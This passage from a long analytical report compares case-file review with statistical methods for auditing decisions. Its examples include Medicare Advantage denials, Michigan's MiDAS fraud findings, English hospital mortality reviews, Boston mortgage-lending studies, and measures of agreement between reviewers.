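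Experts in medical coding and billing read all 430 remaining files. The coding expert settled 268 that raised only administrative questions, such as whether a claim had missed a deadline. The other 162 also needed a judgment on medical necessity, so each went to a physician whose specialty suited the service. If the physician thought the care unnecessary, the denial counted as correct. If the physician thought it necessary, or wanted to consult colleagues, a panel of three physicians discussed the case by phone. When the panel agreed that the care was necessary, a coding expert checked the request against Medicare's coverage rules.

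Under this procedure, one physician could clear the insurer, but it took three to fault it on medical necessity. A physician's mistake in the insurer's favor would usually have gone uncorrected, so the estimates may be somewhat low. The reviewers also knew what the insurer had decided, because every file in the sample was a denial, and the files included the insurer's reasons. This could have biased their judgments in either direction.

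| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Files drawn | 250 | 250 |
| Files left after exclusions | 247 | 183 |
| Estimated share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Estimated number in the week | 1,631 of 12,273 | 28,949 of 160,378 |
| Number of these that insurers reversed within three months | 343 | 10,140 |

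A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that about 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way would produce an interval containing the true rate. It accounts for chance in which files were sampled, but not for mistakes by the people who read them. HHS OIG noted that if every week of 2019 had been like the first week of June, the 15 insurers would have denied 84,812 valid prior authorization requests that year. The same calculation using the ends of the interval gives a range of about 57,000 to 123,000.

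Appeal statistics don't show whether the denials that nobody appeals are mostly correct. The last row of the table helps answer this. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful prior authorization denials within three months. In the sample, they reversed every such denial that someone appealed, so the wrongful denials still standing were ones that nobody had appealed.

### What only the files revealed

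HHS OIG also recorded why each wrongful denial had happened. One common cause was that insurers applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules. For example, one insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Another refused an MRI scan to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain and sciatica because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment.

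Another common cause was that insurers asked doctors for more documents and denied their requests when none arrived, even though the file already contained enough evidence. In one case, an insurer denied a bladder injection for lack of information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, but the doctor had sent those records with the original request.

An insurer misread the file of a 93-year-old who needed a hospital bed, and it also applied an extra criterion. The patient had epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease, rheumatoid arthritis, chronic back pain and stiff joints. The insurer denied a request for a bed with rails, at $150 a month, stating that the only diagnosis in the medical records was hypertension (high blood pressure). Its own criteria required a condition that made an ordinary bed unsuitable, and hypertension is not one. The reviewers found the other conditions in the records and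 concluded that the patient needed the bed and met Medicare's rule for it. The insurer had not reversed the denial when the inspectors requested the file. If its database contained the same mistake as its letter, the patient would have appeared in an aggregate audit as someone with high blood pressure who did not qualify for a hospital bed.

Most wrongful payment denials came from staff oversights and badly programmed systems. One insurer's system refused a $108 claim because it had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physiotherapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only after the inspectors requested the file, and then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims. Tracing one wrong decision to a fault that is still producing others is probably the most useful thing a case-file review can do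 for an automated tool. But the reader of that file could not have known about the other 163 claims, which the insurer had to look for in its own data.

HHS OIG did not estimate how common each cause was among all denials, because the sample contained too few wrongful denials in each group of insurers. A national regulator can therefore use the review to identify problems to fix, but not to rank them reliably by importance.

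### The insurers' reply

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, responded that insurers had approved 95% of prior authorization requests in 2018 and that the inspectors had objected to just 33 of the 247 denials, ThinkAdvisor reported. Both figures are correct, but 33 of 247 is 13.4%, almost exactly the weighted estimate, so the second is the inspectors' own finding in another form.

The 95% approval rate is a share of all requests. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials are wrongful, about 0.7% of all requests, or one in 150, are wrongfully denied. Among denied requests, about one in eight met Medicare's rules. Insurers still cite approval rates. CBS News' *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization for 30% of services* reports that the company says it approves about 92% of prior authorization requests within 24 hours.

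AHIP had a better argument about the reference standard. It blamed many of the disputed denials on a lack of clear guidance from CMS, and HHS OIG partly agreed. CMS allowed insurers to add clinical criteria that did not contradict Medicare's rules, but had never spelled out what counted as a contradiction. The inspectors could therefore establish that traditional Medicare would probably have covered a CT scan, but not that the insurer had broken a rule by requiring an X-ray first. An auditor who applied CMS's looser standard would have found fewer errors in the same files. But unclear guidance does not excuse denying the hospital bed or requesting documents that the insurer already had. HHS OIG asked CMS for clearer guidance and lists that recommendation as implemented in September 2023.

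The review covered each insurer's whole process, including clerks, medical directors, written criteria and ordinary claims software. A medical director, for example, refused the 91-year-old's MRI. HHS OIG did not separate denials that involved an automated tool from the rest, so the 13% is not an error rate for algorithms.

File review could still answer questions about a particular tool. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described how UnitedHealthcare tested a model for authorizing care in early 2021. Staff handled cases faster, and the denial rate rose. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the rate rose because the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. Its explanation may be correct, but the rate could also rise if the model misread records. To tell these explanations apart, an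 independent reviewer would have to read a sample of the cases that the model denied and the original reviewers had approved.

### Michigan's fraud findings

For almost two years, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused people of benefit fraud without any human decision, using a computer system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, describes how the agency demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. The system did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes, it worked from incomplete data, and the wording of its notices led people to admit to fraud inadvertently.

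One fault was that the agency took the wages employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. The employer would report $7,800, which averages $600 a week, so the claimant would appear to have hidden $600 of wages in each of the seven weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

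The agency stopped issuing automated findings in August 2015 and had its staff re-read the old ones, starting with cases the computer had decided alone. In January 2017 it announced that staff would also read the cases in which an employee had played some part (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that a federal judge that month approved an agreement requiring the state to stop collecting money from the accused until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed each finding.

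The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it after the first round of re-reading, and Gilman repeats it ten years later as the error rate for the accusations in general. The underlying count, which appears in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), is 20,965 reversals in 22,427 cases, so the percentage is correct for that batch. But the batch was not typical, because no employee had taken part in those decisions. The state's final totals, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower:

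| Fraud findings | Number re-read | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First round, finished in 2016 (computer only) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final total, computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final total, computer followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final total, all findings | 62,784 | 70% |

The 70% figure combines the two final reversal rates and matches the roughly 44,000 reversals in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The total number of cases is less certain. In 2016 there were 53,633 flagged cases, but the final statement covers 62,784 plus another 4,955 that had gone through appeals, and it does not explain the increase. None of these totals supports a 93% failure rate for the whole programme.

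According to the final statement, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had still been overpaid, but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers checked first whether the agency had overpaid the claimant and then whether the claimant had tried to deceive it. By that test, 70% of the fraud accusations failed. The share of people who owed nothing must have been smaller, but the statement does not give it.

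The reviewers reversed most of the agency's findings, so there is little reason to suspect that they favoured the agency, even though they worked for it. A bias in the other direction is more plausible. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of those claimants may really have concealed their earnings. Reversal was still right without proof, but it means that the reversal rate measures how many accusations lacked enough evidence, not how many of the accused were honest.

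Even when an investigator had taken part, 44% of findings failed, so involving a person did not guarantee a sound decision. The figure does not measure how much investigators improved on the computer's decisions, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them from those it decided alone.

Few of the accused had appealed. The 4,955 cases that ended in appeals were about 7% of all the findings in the final statement, and most of the unappealed findings turned out to be unsupported. Some people may not have appealed because they did not understand the accusation. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

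The re-reading led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court also approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The automated findings had stopped more than eight years earlier.

### From one case to a faulty rule

MiDAS did not follow the law it was supposed to apply. Fraud required an intention to deceive, but the software accused people when records did not match. Whether someone had worked while claiming benefits depended on particular weeks, but the software calculated by whole quarters. Gules-Guctas found similar failures in other programmes in *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, which analysed 71 federal and state court dockets (the records of lawsuits) in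 which people challenged algorithmic decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. Decisions departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or system limits caused errors in translating a statute into computer logic.

A lawsuit reveals such a fault because someone has to explain how the system reached a particular result and compare it with what the law required. A reader of case files can do the same if the file shows the calculation. In the wage example, three facts would be enough for the reader to detect the averaging: a quarterly total of $7,800, a dismissal date in the sixth week, and an accusation about the seventh week.

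Court cases are a targeted and unusual sample because most people who receive a wrong decision never sue, so the 71 dockets cannot show how often benefit algorithms fail. But frequency matters less once an auditor has found a faulty rule in the code. Unlike a clerk's mistake in one file, the rule will affect everyone in the same circumstances, so the auditor can search the database for those people.

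Tools that learn from data have no written rule to find, but reading their failures can still reveal a pattern. In 2022 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet Digital Health* of a model that looked for hip fractures on X-rays. The model scored 0.994 and radiologists scored 0.969, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of fractured from intact hips. When the auditors examined the model's errors, they found that it failed more often on abnormal bones, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. Patients with such bones are rare, so errors on them hardly lower the overall score. An auditor who knows about the pattern can calculate a separate error rate for this group, but would have had little reason to do so before someone noticed it.

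The auditors used statistics to find another fault in the same model. At a second hospital, the cut-off for reporting a fracture gave a different balance between missed fractures and false alarms. A reader looking at one X-ray could not have noticed that. The audit is four years old and its scores describe only that model, but auditors can examine newer models' errors in the same way.

### An audit that opened no files

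On 12 November 2026 UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, published an audit of its medical policies, the documents that set out when it will cover a treatment. The two firms it hired, FTI Consulting and the physician-led Rubrum Advising, examined how the company develops and maintains the policies and looked closely at nine of them. According to the company's own summary, *Care Services Management Report and Context*, all nine met the review's criteria and had support in clinical research. In *A message from our CEO*, chief executive Hemsley presented the audit as part of a commitment to transparency.

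Singh, in *UnitedHealthcare Policy Assessment Urges Clearer Provider Guidance*, reports that the audit of UnitedHealthcare's policies did not cover individual coverage decisions, drug and behavioural health policies, costs, or whether the company's reviews of the clinical literature were complete. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, criticised the omission of individual decisions, pointing out that the company's plans cover more than 48 million people whose care depends on how it applies the policies.

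Auditing written criteria is still useful. If an insurer requires an X-ray before every CT scan, an auditor can find that rule in the policy and compare it with Medicare's without opening any case files. One such comparison could address the cause of hundreds of denials. But the 93-year-old's request for a hospital bed failed because the insurer misread the medical records, which even a perfect policy would not have prevented. Singh reports that the consultants found the policies long and dense, which made them hard for doctors and members to use. An auditor would need the case files to determine whether this also leads to wrong decisions.

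UnitedHealth's previous review, from December 2025, also examined decisions only indirectly. FTI read 62 audits that outside regulators had already done of the company's Medicare, Medicaid and commercial business. The company reports that its Medicaid and commercial plans complied fully with accreditation benchmarks, but its summary includes no such result for Medicare, the programme in which HHS OIG had found the wrongful denials.

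### What a reader of files will miss

In each of these cases, reading the files would have left some questions open. The clearest example is whether outcomes differ between groups, as with the racial bias in the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The 2022 Medicare review could hardly have compared groups, because dividing the 33 wrongful prior authorization denials it found by race, sex or income would have left only a handful in each.

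A dated file shows how long one patient waited. In the Medicare review, an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb lining got approval for a CT scan five weeks after the first request, although the original documents had been sufficient. But the insurer's file may not show what happened to the cancer in those five weeks. A sample of denials also leaves out requests that the insurer approved after weeks of questions, because those count as approvals. Timestamps for all requests would give a much better picture of waiting times.

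People who never applied have no file. The American Medical Association found that doctors' offices spend an average of 12 hours a week seeking insurers' approval, according to CBS News. Some doctors probably respond by not requesting a treatment they expect the insurer to refuse. If a tool becomes so strict that doctors stop requesting a certain scan, the number of wrongful denials can fall even though fewer patients get the scan. To detect this, an auditor would have to look for a drop in requests or ask the doctors.

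A file can also lack the fact that would have changed the decision. HHS OIG relied on records that the insurers sent and could not verify that they were complete. Michigan's staff also looked beyond the file. By May 2017, they had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, 15% of them because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and another 7.5% because of information that had arrived after the original decision. A reviewer who read only what was in the file on the day of the accusation would probably have upheld many of the findings in these two groups.

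Neither review could find wrongful approvals, because the Medicare reviewers read only denials and the Michigan staff read only findings of fraud. Wrongful approvals can also be expensive. State auditors found that the Michigan agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, some of it to people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

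At least one cause of undue leniency was a gap in the software. In its reply to the auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that MiDAS was not programmed to rule on certain kinds of deliberate misrepresentation in pandemic claims, such as false documents about eligibility for a special federal benefit, or to impose fraud penalties on the resulting overpayments. Staff could have re-read every fraud finding MiDAS issued without discovering this gap, because it issued none in these cases.

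## When both methods examine the same institutions, do they agree?

HHS OIG read denied requests, and Obermeyer and colleagues compared group averages, but they studied different institutions, so their work cannot show whether either method would have confirmed the other's findings. Researchers have tried both methods on the same institutions in two older fields, hospital deaths in England and mortgage lending in the United States. In those fields, doctors and loan officers made the decisions rather than AI tools. People are less consistent than software, so a faulty tool might leave a clearer pattern in the statistics than a faulty hospital does.

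### Hospital deaths in England

A standardised mortality ratio compares the number of patients who died in a hospital with the number who would have died if similar patients had faced the national average risk:

standardised mortality ratio = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

A hospital with 1,100 deaths where statisticians expected 1,000 has a ratio of 110. Statisticians calculate expected deaths from routine administrative records, which do not capture how severe a patient's main illness was. If the hospital starts recording its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly, the expected number might rise to 1,100 and the ratio fall to 100, even though the same people died.

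The other method is retrospective case record review, in which a doctor reads the notes of a patient who has died and judges whether better care would have prevented the death. In 2013 an official review of the National Health Service picked 14 hospital trusts (organisations that run one or more hospitals) for close inspection because their mortality ratios had been high for two years. It also recommended a study of whether high ratios were linked to avoidable deaths.

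Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) did that study in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*. They chose 34 trusts whose mortality ratios covered the whole range and drew 100 deaths at random from each, 3,400 in all. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the case files, working only at trusts they had no previous connection with. For each death, the doctor first decided whether a problem in care, such as a missed diagnosis or the wrong treatment, had contributed to it. If so, the doctor rated how likely it was that the patient could have survived, and discussed any possibly avoidable death with an expert reviewer. The study counted a death as avoidable if that likelihood was above 50%.

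By that standard, 123 deaths were avoidable, or 3.6% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 4.3%). The reviewers called only four of them definitely avoidable. Trusts with high mortality ratios had only a slightly higher share of avoidable deaths than the others. A ten-point difference in the ratio, such as 115 instead of 105, was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in that share. The confidence interval for the rise is −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with no link. A second mortality ratio used in England gave almost the same result.

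One explanation is that the ratio does not measure avoidable death. If a hospital had 1,000 deaths, as many as expected, and 36 were avoidable, a decline in care that doubled the avoidable deaths would raise the total to 1,036 and the ratio from 100 to only 103.6. Ordinary differences in record-keeping between hospitals could hide a change of that size.

The other explanation is that a link exists but the file review was too imprecise to find it. In a sample of 100 files, a trust with average care would have three or four avoidable deaths, but could easily have one or six by chance. The reviewers were also unreliable. When two doctors reviewed the same 486 deaths, their agreement on which were avoidable scored 0.45, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Hogan and colleagues had planned a sample with a good chance of detecting a rise of 1.4 points, so they could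 have missed a smaller one. They doubted that more files would reveal an important link, because the share of deaths that were avoidable varied so little between trusts.

The study is better evidence against using the ratio to treat every death above the expected number as avoidable. Suppose two hospitals each expect 1,000 deaths, and one has 1,050 while the other has 1,150. At the average rate, about 38 of the first hospital's deaths are avoidable. If the second hospital had the same 38 and its 100 additional deaths were all avoidable too, its avoidable share would be 12%, more than eight points higher. Even if reviewers had recognised only half of those additional deaths as avoidable, they would have recorded a gap of about four points, well above the 0.7 at the top of the study's interval.

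The file review had a problem too, because its results changed over time for reasons that may have had little to do with care. Reviewers judged 5.2% of deaths avoidable in the ten trusts studied for 2009, but 3.0% in the 24 studied for 2012/13. Care may have improved, but the later patients also appeared sicker, the form's questions differed slightly, and Hogan and colleagues suspected that doctors had become more reluctant to criticise one another. The later reviewers also knew the study's purpose and could have looked up each trust's ratio, which might have created a false link between the ratio and their judgments.

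The UK government nonetheless planned to rank hospitals by avoidable deaths, using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, called the approach unsuitable, partly because it is hard to tell whether a given death was avoidable. The sample for each trust would also be far too small. Divided among England's 141 acute trusts, 2,000 reviews would cover about 14 deaths per trust, including an average of 0.5 avoidable deaths.

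Hogan and colleagues recommended neither measure for comparing whole hospitals. They thought mortality ratios could be useful in areas such as intensive care and high-risk surgery, where death is common and detailed clinical data allow a fair adjustment for risk. They wanted hospitals to keep reading the records of patients who die, to find and correct local problems in care.

### Mortgage denials in Boston

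In the mortgage dispute, the statistics came first, and the files examined later seemed to contradict them. A 1989 change in the law required US lenders to report the outcome of every mortgage application, along with the applicant's race, sex and income. The 1990 data showed that lenders in the Boston area had rejected about 30% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11% of white applicants. Lenders replied that the data left out the most important facts, such as credit history, existing debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

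The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked 131 lenders for 38 more facts about each applicant. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, reported the results, which had first appeared as a working paper in 1992. Their sample had more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and about 2,300 white ones. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each of several facts changes the probability of an outcome:

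ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × minority

Here p is the probability of denial, each x is a fact about the application, and "minority" is 1 for a Black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. If c is zero, race makes no difference once the other facts are in the equation. Browne and Tootell, who co-wrote the study, gave c as 0.62 in a 1995 article. That value multiplies the odds of denial by about 1.9, so an applicant who would have a 10% chance of denial if white would have a 17% chance if Black or Hispanic.

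The added facts explained much of the original gap. Before the researchers included them, minority applicants were 2.7 times as likely to be denied as white applicants, and afterwards about 1.6 times as likely. The researchers attributed the remainder to discrimination. But the Boston Fed was not the lenders' main regulator, so the researchers had never seen a loan file and had to rely on what the lenders wrote in the survey.

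### What examiners found in the loan files

Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises some of the banks, could read the files. The regulators asked the Boston Fed to identify applications that were denied even though its equation put the chance of denial below 50%, and FDIC examiners read about 100 of those files. David Horne of the FDIC then used the examiners' notes to test the study.

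Browne and Tootell, defending their own work, reported that Horne had found serious data errors in 57% of the files. Some were real errors, such as a couple's work history recorded as two years when it was two months. But Horne also counted entries that were correct under the reporting rules. In some, the lender had offered a loan on different terms and recorded a denial when the applicant refused. In others, a private mortgage insurer had declined to cover the loan. Horne thought neither should count as a rejection by the lender.

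Horne (1997), in *Mortgage Lending, Race, and Model-Specification*, concluded that minor changes to the equation, based on the files' contents, eliminated the race effect among FDIC-supervised lenders. He doubted that such models could provide reliable information about bias.

Browne and Tootell had already obtained the corrected data behind an earlier version of his paper and put them into their own equation. They also tested his claim that two lenders with many minority applicants accounted for the result. Their coefficients convert to these differences in the odds of denial:

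| Lenders included | Minority odds of denial, original data | Minority odds of denial, Horne's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| All lenders | 1.9 times white odds | 1.7 times |
| All except the two | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| FDIC-supervised lenders | 2.9 times | 2.5 times |
| FDIC-supervised, except the two | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |

All eight estimates are statistically significant, so the factual corrections from the files mattered little. According to Browne and Tootell, the race effect disappeared only when Horne made further changes, including counting insurance rejections and counteroffers that applicants refused as approvals. This is partly reasonable, since a lender that offers a slightly smaller loan has hardly turned the applicant away. But if lenders made worse counteroffers to minority applicants, counting them all as approvals would hide the difference.

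Another change added the lenders' answers to a survey question on whether the applicant's credit history had met their guidelines. Lenders answered after deciding the application, so one that had denied a loan had an obvious reason to answer no. Browne and Tootell found that the answers depended partly on things unrelated to credit history, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Adding the answers therefore comes close to using a lender's decision to explain that same decision.

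Two other teams reanalysed the Boston data. Glennon and Stengel, working at another bank regulator, found numerous errors, but correcting the obvious ones hardly changed the race effect. Their paper, *An Evaluation of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's Study* (1994), offered a "qualified confirmation". Researchers at the mortgage company Fannie Mae also decided that the flaws did not invalidate the study, according to American Banker's *Fannie Mae Review of Boston Fed Study Confirms Loan Bias*. Neither result fully answers Horne, because both teams worked from the survey data and could not correct mistakes that only the files would reveal.

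### Why a denied file nearly always contains a reason

The examiners' choice of files was a greater weakness than anything in the corrections. They sampled denials that looked like mistakes by the equation, but a denial with a predicted probability below 50% is not a mistake. Glennon and Stengel gave the example of 50 applications that each have a 10% chance of denial. If the model is accurate, lenders will deny five of them on average, even though each denial was unlikely.

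The examiners were also likely to find a justification in almost any file they opened, because most applicants in Boston exceeded some guideline on debt or had a blemish on their credit record. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants each have one unpaid bill, and a lender denies 10 of the white applicants and 20 of the Black applicants. Someone who reads the 30 denied files will find an unpaid bill in every one and can fairly call each denial defensible. The reader would also need the 170 approved files to see that the lender excused the bill more often for white applicants.

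The FDIC examiners did look at some approvals, and their findings support the Boston Fed. According to Browne and Tootell's account of the examiners' summary, the examiners often thought a poor credit history or heavy debts justified a denial, yet could find approved applicants with the same problem. Some of those applicants had strengths that made up for it, but lenders clearly did not reject applicants automatically because of it.

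Bostic (1997), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, narrowed the finding further. He found significant racial differences only among "marginal" applicants, and none among people with higher incomes or no credit problems. He took this as evidence against general discrimination, but thought little could be concluded from the data about whether marginal applicants had suffered any. Lenders also have the most discretion in marginal cases, and someone reading those files can most easily find a respectable reason for either decision.

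An audit of an insurer's tool would have the same difficulty if its readers saw only denied requests. They could identify requests that plainly met the rules, as the Medicare reviewers did. But where the criteria leave room for judgment, they could not tell whether the tool had applied those criteria more strictly to some patients than to others.

### Comparing matched files

Bank examiners developed a way to include approved files in the comparison. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) describes how Federal Reserve staff examined one large mortgage lender. This was the procedure in 2000 and may not match current rules.

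The examiners began with the data lenders must report. They matched each minority application with white applications for a similar loan amount, from people with similar incomes, in the same area and quarter. In one metropolitan area, the lender had denied 17.3% of minority applications for ordinary home-purchase loans and 8.4% of the matched white ones. The examiners considered this gap fairly modest but decided to collect more data, partly because the lender had never had a detailed statistical review of its fair-lending record.

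They next drew 420 loan files, of which 340 were usable, and recorded 72 items for each. The lender had denied 30 of the 154 minority applications and 13 of the 186 white applications. A regression based on the lender's policies still showed a significant difference between the two groups. For an otherwise typical applicant who wanted to borrow more than 80% of the home's value, the estimated chance of approval was 93% if the applicant was white and 81% if not.

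In the last step, a computer program paired denied applications with approved ones that looked no better qualified once the effect of race was removed. The examiners read the pairs for facts that the regression had left out, and in this case they read all 43 denials. The bank had denied 20 of them mainly because documents were missing or it could not verify information such as the applicant's income. Other files recorded unpaid debts sent to collection agencies, or a flat in a building with many vacancies. The examiners found no evidence of illegal discrimination.

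Calem and Longhofer present this as a success for the combined method, and the file review did uncover facts that the regression lacked, such as whether a debt in collection was still unpaid. The examiners had recorded only whether an applicant had ever had one. Calem and Longhofer had good reason to doubt the regression result, but their own explanation is weaker than it looks. When they left out the applications that had failed for missing or unverified information, the regression still showed a significant racial gap. They attributed the remaining gap partly to unpaid debts in collection, after finding no pair of comparable applicants with such debts whom the lender had treated differently. But only six of the 43 denied files list such a debt, five of them from minority applicants, which is too few to rule out a modest difference in treatment. Recording unpaid debts for all 340 applications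 and running the regression again would have been a stronger test.

Missing documents raise a harder problem, because the lender helps to determine what a file contains. If a loan officer telephones white applicants for a missing payslip but rejects minority applicants who lack one, the minority files will be incomplete and each rejection will look correct. Browne and Tootell mention a suspicion in the industry that lenders coached white applicants in this way and so gave them "thicker" files, though the Boston study had no evidence on whether this happened. The Federal Reserve examiners considered the possibility and found no sign that the bank had spent less time on minority files.

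A lender can therefore have a legitimate reason in every denied file and still show a biased pattern of decisions. A racial gap in a regression also doesn't mean that any particular denial was wrong, and the gap may come from a fact that nobody entered in the data. When the two methods disagree, the next step is to check whether the reasons in the denied files also appear in approved ones, and how often. The files can also expose bias that a regression misses. Calem and Longhofer note that a loan officer's handwritten comments may prompt further questions, so the examiners read files even when the statistics showed no sign of bias.

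The Boston figures are for 1990 and provide little evidence about lenders today. Since 2018 the reported data have included credit scores, debt ratios and loan-to-value ratios, so researchers can account for them without a special survey. Using the 2020 data, an FDIC economist found that denial rates for Black and Hispanic applicants were still 2 to 3 percentage points higher after he controlled for such factors, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022). A Federal Reserve study found that racial bias had played only "a limited role" in recent disparities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed study finds ‘limited role’ for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022).

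The FDIC economist warned against reading the remaining gap as evidence of discrimination. In CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022), he explains that lenders may also consider past bankruptcies, past foreclosures and how long someone has held a job. Lenders do not have to report those facts, so an examiner still has to read the loan files of both approved and denied applicants to find out whether they account for the gap.

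## Can professional reviewers recognise a wrong decision?

A case-file review uses the reader's judgment as the reference standard, so any mistake by the reader becomes an error in the audit's findings about the tool. There is no record of correct answers to show how often readers are wrong, so researchers have instead given several readers the same file, changed one detail in a file to see whether the verdict changes, or observed how people respond to bad advice from a machine.

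### Agreement between two readers

Suppose two reviewers independently read the same 100 denials. Each marks 10 as wrong, but only four files are on both lists:

| | Second reviewer: wrong | Second reviewer: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First reviewer: correct | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 files, the four that both marked and the 84 that neither did. But they would also agree on most files by luck. If each reviewer marked 10 files at random, the chance that both would mark a given file is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that neither would is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. They would therefore agree on about 82% of the files without reading any of them. Kappa is a measure of agreement that removes this element of chance:

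kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything.

Both reviewers found an error rate of 10%, so an auditor would publish the same figure after hiring either of them. But one reviewer would uphold six of the ten denials that the other would reverse, so the result for those patients would depend on who reviewed their files. This kind of disagreement matters less in an audit that only estimates an error rate than in one that lets the reviewer overturn decisions.

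Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If each reviewer had marked 50 of the 100 files and they had again agreed on 88, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.76. A low kappa from an audit where errors are rare therefore can't be compared directly with a high one from an audit where they are common.

The agreement score of 0.45 for avoidable deaths in English hospitals was a kappa. To improve agreement, Hogan and colleagues chose experienced doctors and gave them a day's training, written guidance and a structured form. Reviewers without that support would probably agree less.

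### Preventable deaths and the lone reviewer

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, published a widely quoted estimate that medical errors in hospitals kill up to about 100,000 Americans a year. The estimate rested on studies in which doctors read patients' records. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a test of that method in JAMA in 2001. Fourteen trained internists carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, so most deaths were reviewed independently by several of them.

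The first results resembled those of earlier studies. The reviewers thought that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* (2001). But the reviewers often disagreed about the same patient. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how long the patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have survived for three months or more in good cognitive health if their care had been optimal. Disagreement explains only part of the fall from 6% to 0.5%, because the lower figure reflects both adjustments.

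Disagreement between reviewers can inflate a count of preventable deaths because their mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose four doctors read the same file and put the chance that better care would have saved the patient at 0%, 0%, 5% and 75%. The average is 20%, but a study with one reader per death has a one in four chance of picking the last doctor and recording a preventable death. When nearly all deaths are unavoidable, a lone reviewer has many more chances to record a preventable death wrongly than to miss a real one.

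*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, a later study, shows how much individual reviewers can differ. Thirteen physicians rated summaries of 480 deaths on a scale from 0 to 100, and each death received four ratings. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14, meaning that only about a seventh of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the cases. A statistical model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. Even for those deaths, half of the individual ratings were 25 or below, and only a quarter were above 50.

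Turning such ratings into a yes or no adds a further error. Abel and Lyratzopoulos imagined 100 deaths that each had a 60% chance of being preventable. Better care would have saved about 60 of these patients, but a reviewer who calls every death above 50% preventable would count all 100. If each death had a 20% chance, better care would have saved about 20 patients, but the reviewer would count none. They recommended keeping the reviewers' probabilities and averaging them. This removes the cut-off, but the result still depends on reviewers choosing sensible probabilities.

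Reviewing denied insurance requests is in one respect easier than judging whether a death was preventable, which requires a doctor to imagine what would have happened under different care. A reviewer checking whether a patient had six weeks of physiotherapy before an MRI scan only has to find the dates, so I expect much better agreement there. But many coverage rules also require care to be "medically necessary", and judging that involves some of the same guesswork.

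### Knowing how the case turned out

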